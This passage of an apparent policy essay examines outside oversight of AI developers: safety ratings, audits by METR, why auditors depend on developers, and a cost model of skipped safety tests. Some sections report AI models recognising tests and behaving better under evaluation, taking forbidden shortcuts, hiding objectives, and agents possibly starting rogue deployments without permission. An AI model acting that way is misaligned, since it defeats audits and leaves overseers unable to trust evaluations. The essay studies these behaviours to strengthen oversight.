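Ratings put pressure on companies even when there has been no incident. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades developers on their safety practices. The table shows the overall grades for the six companies that appeared in all of the first three editions. Scores are on a scale where an A is worth 4.

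| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |

The average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then to 1.74, but the institute changed its method and the panel's membership along the way. It used 42 indicators in the first edition, 33 in the second and 35 in the third. Zhipu's score fell by almost half and then recovered within a year. Its safety practices probably did not change that much, so a difference in method or graders may shift a score by half a point, about as much as the whole rise in the average.

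Even a real improvement could have had other causes. The EU finished its code of practice in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. Both gave companies a reason to publish safety frameworks, which raise their scores on the index. Developers were also selling to more large businesses, whose buyers ask about security. Some companies may only have described practices they already had.

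A good grade for a stated policy also shows little about how well the policy works. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI said in answer to a survey question that it "has developed and continues to improve incident response programs". The following June, its on-call staff let the test that led to the Hugging Face attack continue despite a security alert. OpenAI's answer may have been true, but it didn't show how the staff would handle a real warning.

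There is better evidence that ratings can get companies to disclose more. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored developers on 100 indicators of what they make public, and the average score was 37. For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked developers to report on themselves. The average rose to 58, and developers disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each. Since they supplied this information for the index, the index very likely caused its release. But only companies willing to take part submitted reports. By the third edition, in December 2025, the average had fallen to about 40. The researchers had made some indicators more demanding and included different companies, so the fall does not prove that developers became more secretive. It does suggest that ratings must keep developers under pressure if gains in disclosure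 are to last.

Companies have also kept some of their voluntary promises and not others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for what was public, so these low scores mean that outsiders had almost no way to tell whether companies had kept this promise. The companies may still have had good security.

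A promise with a deadline seems to have had more effect. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI published a framework or a draft in the ten days or so before the Paris meeting. The deadline probably caused them to publish when they did, and some might not have published at all without it. But several others missed it and faced no formal penalty, and a framework written to meet a deadline may not change how a company tests its models.

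Research on restaurant hygiene grades gives a reason for caution about public ratings. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display their grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell, and the grades became a famous example of how publicity can improve behaviour. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the data and found no sign that the grades had reduced illness once they accounted for a salmonella outbreak. The outbreak had raised admissions across southern California before the grades appeared, and much of the later fall came from the outbreak ending.

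Other ratings may have changed companies' behavior. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied companies that received environmental ratings for the first time. Those with poor ratings later cut their pollution more than other companies did. The improvement was greatest in heavily regulated industries, where a bad rating might attract the attention of officials with enforcement powers.

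## Where AI developers differ from governments and armed groups

Some research on report-only bodies covers businesses, such as factories and restaurants, but most of it concerns governments and armed groups. AI developers differ from governments and armed groups in several ways, most of which make an observer's work harder.

### A handful of companies

Indonesia had more than 500,000 polling stations in 2004, so observers could visit only a tiny share and parties could cheat at the rest. Only a few companies train frontier models, and METR assessed four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) in one exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A modest oversight body could keep someone at every major developer all year. Such a body would be stronger than an election mission because it wouldn't have to leave any site unwatched.

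A developer can still move misconduct to models that only its staff use. Auditors can respond by choosing at random which training runs, dates or agents' records to inspect, much as the investigators at OpenAI did with the agents' messages.

Having so few developers makes it hard to test whether audits work. Auditing a random half of five companies and comparing them with the rest would reveal little, so the evidence will have to come mostly from within companies or from case studies. Each developer also has more bargaining power over its assessors than a single government has over election observers, because an assessment of four developers loses a quarter of its coverage if one withdraws.

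In Hyde's theory, governments that cheat invite observers because everyone notices a refusal. METR, however, let companies leave its pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing company refused, withdrew or was never invited, so a company loses very little by refusing.

### What outsiders can see

Almost nobody outside a developer sees a training run or a model that only employees use, whereas voters, party agents and journalists see what happens at a polling station, and villagers hear the shells that break a ceasefire. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) found that the risks of using models internally before release were still largely outside the scope of external checks.

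METR's pilot went further a few months later. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

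Between August and October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust its judgment about that evidence. By contrast, when an election mission reports fraud at a polling station, the parties'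 own agents can often confirm or dispute it.

An AI auditor could see far more than an election observer, because a developer's computers can record every instruction an agent receives and every action it takes. But for now the auditor is weaker, because the developer decides how much of this record to show and how much the auditor may publish.

### Disputed standards

People disagree about how much safety testing is enough, whereas everyone agrees that stuffing a ballot box is fraud. AI developers also largely write their own standards.

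Even a numerical standard may leave room for dispute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as crossed when the company's models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. By early November, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic decided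 that its next model did not trigger its autonomy threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes that decision based on METR's estimate.

People can honestly disagree about this evidence. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The wording of the threshold also matters. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. That would meet a threshold of a doubling caused mainly by AI, but not one of a doubling caused by AI alone.

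A report-only body is weaker when standards are disputed, because a developer can reject an unfavourable finding without lying about any fact. Its findings are harder to reject when it checks whether a developer did something specific it had promised to do, such as running a named test before a certain date.

### Dependence on the developer

Election observers need a government's permission to enter the country, but they bring their own staff and can count ballots without the ruling party's equipment. AI evaluators need access to the developer's models, and often its help to run them.

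METR relies on donations, and Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that it does not accept payment from frontier developers for evaluations. But developers have given it free access to their models, and it has to compete with them for staff.

METR acknowledges that this dependence affected its four-company pilot. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not especially relevant to its main assessment, and it objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which removes one of the main pressures that public ratings create. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which gave METR an important freedom.

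Experts also move between companies and the organisations that scrutinise them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists 18 writers and advisers. By the time it came out, one worked at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread useful knowledge, but they may also make reviewers reluctant to offend a possible future employer, although the list does not show that anyone held back.

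### Reports about last season's models

An election mission gives its first verdict the day after the vote, and the government usually has years to act on the final report before the next national election. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure showing that frontier developers were releasing major models about every 110 days, and some have since sped up. Anthropic released new models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026.

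On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by that date. The warning was much less useful by the time METR published it, because 16 weeks had passed and Anthropic had made two more releases. Anthropic announced a third four days later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

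Evaluations may also become slower or less certain as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Gomez and colleagues expect tests of a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, checks of security and monitoring systems more slowly, and checks of how a company makes decisions most slowly. For example, a finding that managers can overrule the safety team without telling the board may remain true through several releases. Frequent releases therefore weaken audits of individual models much more than audits of the company. They also let an auditor return within months to see whether the developer has fixed a fault.

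### Who could act on a report about a company?

Voters, protesters and aid donors can respond to a report about a government. A report about an AI developer has different readers, some of whom could cost the company a great deal of money.

Courts have the clearest record so far, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws on the company's own publications. Court cases can also be very expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, and an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission. The settlement shows how large *L* can be, but it did not arise from an outside safety report.

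Insurers could reward developers that do well in audits with lower premiums, but many are trying to avoid AI risk altogether. In July 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude it. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). An insurer that excludes all AI risk has no reason to read audits and treats careful and careless developers alike. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes policies to strengthen the market.

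The exclusions could still put some pressure on developers if business customers ask them to bear more of the losses. Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses without a fixed limit) and the rising cost of insuring the company's directors. These costs would encourage safer conduct more strongly if they fell after a good audit.

A public share offering can force a developer to disclose more. The State of AI points out that warnings about catastrophe had helped Anthropic's image as a safety-conscious company, whereas the warnings in a prospectus are legal statements to people deciding whether to buy shares. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026)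 puts the risk section at about 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 for Meta's offering. One listed risk was that models might develop too fast for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, two weeks after METR published its assessment, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price, as reported in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The price might have been higher without the warnings, but nobody can observe that. Investors may also welcome findings that alarm safety researchers. For example, if AI has doubled the pace of a company's research, the company's products may improve faster than its competitors'. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm a model does to other people, so they are more likely to react to a report that makes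 them expect fines or lost sales.

Large customers can act quickly, but they may not want more safety. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government had sought permission to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

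In the Pentagon dispute, a customer penalised a developer for keeping restrictions on its models. Other customers might instead penalise a developer for weak safeguards. The prospectus warns that customers could delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts, but it attributes this risk to the Pentagon dispute.

Employees often know more than auditors do, and they are hard to replace. The State of AI describes an employee named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned over the risks shortly before the share offering. Coxon thought the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead. The resignation is evidence that employees act on what they see at work, but not that they respond to outside reports.

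Developers may also respond themselves. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released the model. At the end of November, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and wanted mandatory checks on AI. This was less than four weeks after METR's assessment, but the timing alone does not show that the assessment caused the delay.

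Of these responses, only the lawsuit is both a penalty from outsiders and clearly based on published accounts of what a developer's models did. The others show that insurers, investors, customers and employees have some power over developers, but not that a critical audit would lead them to use it.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a ballot box watched by election observers, an AI model may be able to detect when it is being tested and behave differently as a result. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that installed software to make its diesel cars pollute less during emissions tests than on the road. However, an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so the results may mislead an honest developer as badly as its auditor.

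Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. The experiment did not test whether models would notice a test unprompted or change their behaviour because of it.

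There is some evidence that AI models change their behaviour when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test, which it calls very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single artificial task, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere.

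Anthropic analysed audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and found signs in 43% of them that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

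More reassuringly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. But a model might recognise a test without saying so. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline", partly because the models have become better at hiding their objectives.

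All this makes a clean report less informative. The strict monitor described earlier would pass 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so a pass would raise a 0.5 chance that a model is safe to 0.83. Suppose instead that an unsafe model recognises half of its tests and behaves well enough in those to pass as often as a safe one. Unsafe models would then pass about 58% of the time, and a pass would raise the chance of safety only to 0.62. If they recognised 90% of tests, a pass would raise it only to 0.52.

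Hiring more auditors may not help much. Auditors who make separate mistakes can correct one another, but a model that detects all their tests can pass every one. Even competent, independent and honest auditors could then publish the same wrong conclusion.

A test might also exaggerate the danger a model poses in ordinary use. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave badly in a test because it believes its actions have no real consequences. However, a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation could do serious harm.

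Auditors can reduce the problem of models behaving differently in tests by studying records of real work, including work inside the company, and by examining a model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Both methods require access that developers control.

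### Would a developer skip a promised test?

Suppose a developer has promised to run a two-week safety test before its own staff use a new model. Using the model two weeks sooner is worth $20 million to the company (*G* = 20). An outside auditor has an even chance of discovering and reporting a broken promise (*p* = 0.5). There is a one-in-ten chance that a court, regulator or customer acts on the report (*a* = 0.1), in which case the developer loses $100 million (*L* = 100). These numbers are illustrative.

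The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = $5 million. A developer that cares only about money will skip the test. Each row of the table except the last changes one thing.

| Change | Expected loss ($ million) | Gain from skipping ($ million) | Does it run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 | No |
| The auditor always finds out (*p* = 1) | 10 | 20 | No |
| The loss doubles (*L* = 200) | 10 | 20 | No |
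| Someone acts on half of such reports (*a* = 0.5) | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| The test takes three days instead of two weeks | 5 | About 4 | Yes |
| California's maximum fine of $1 million is certain, but there is no other loss | 1 | 20 | No |

The chance that someone acts on the report, *a*, matters most here. Doubling *p*, *a* or *L* has the same effect on the expected loss, but *p* can at most double, while *a* could rise tenfold. If *a* stays at 0.1, even a perfect auditor cannot deter the developer.

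If no auditor had access to the developer's internal work and *p* were 0.05, the expected loss would be only $5 million even if every report led to action. With these values of *G* and *L*, the developer can have a financial reason to run the test only if both *p* and *a* are above 0.2. Improving access therefore comes first when nobody can see inside the company, but after that the main obstacle is getting someone to act on the reports.

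Competition can outweigh both. If a rival is about to release a better model, a two-week lead might be worth $150 million, and even a certain loss of $100 million would not stop the developer from skipping the test. Shortening the test would help here too, but at that rate even a three-day delay would cost about $32 million. The auditor's chance of finding out would still be 0.5, so someone would have to act on roughly two reports in three for skipping the test to cost the developer more, on average, than running it.
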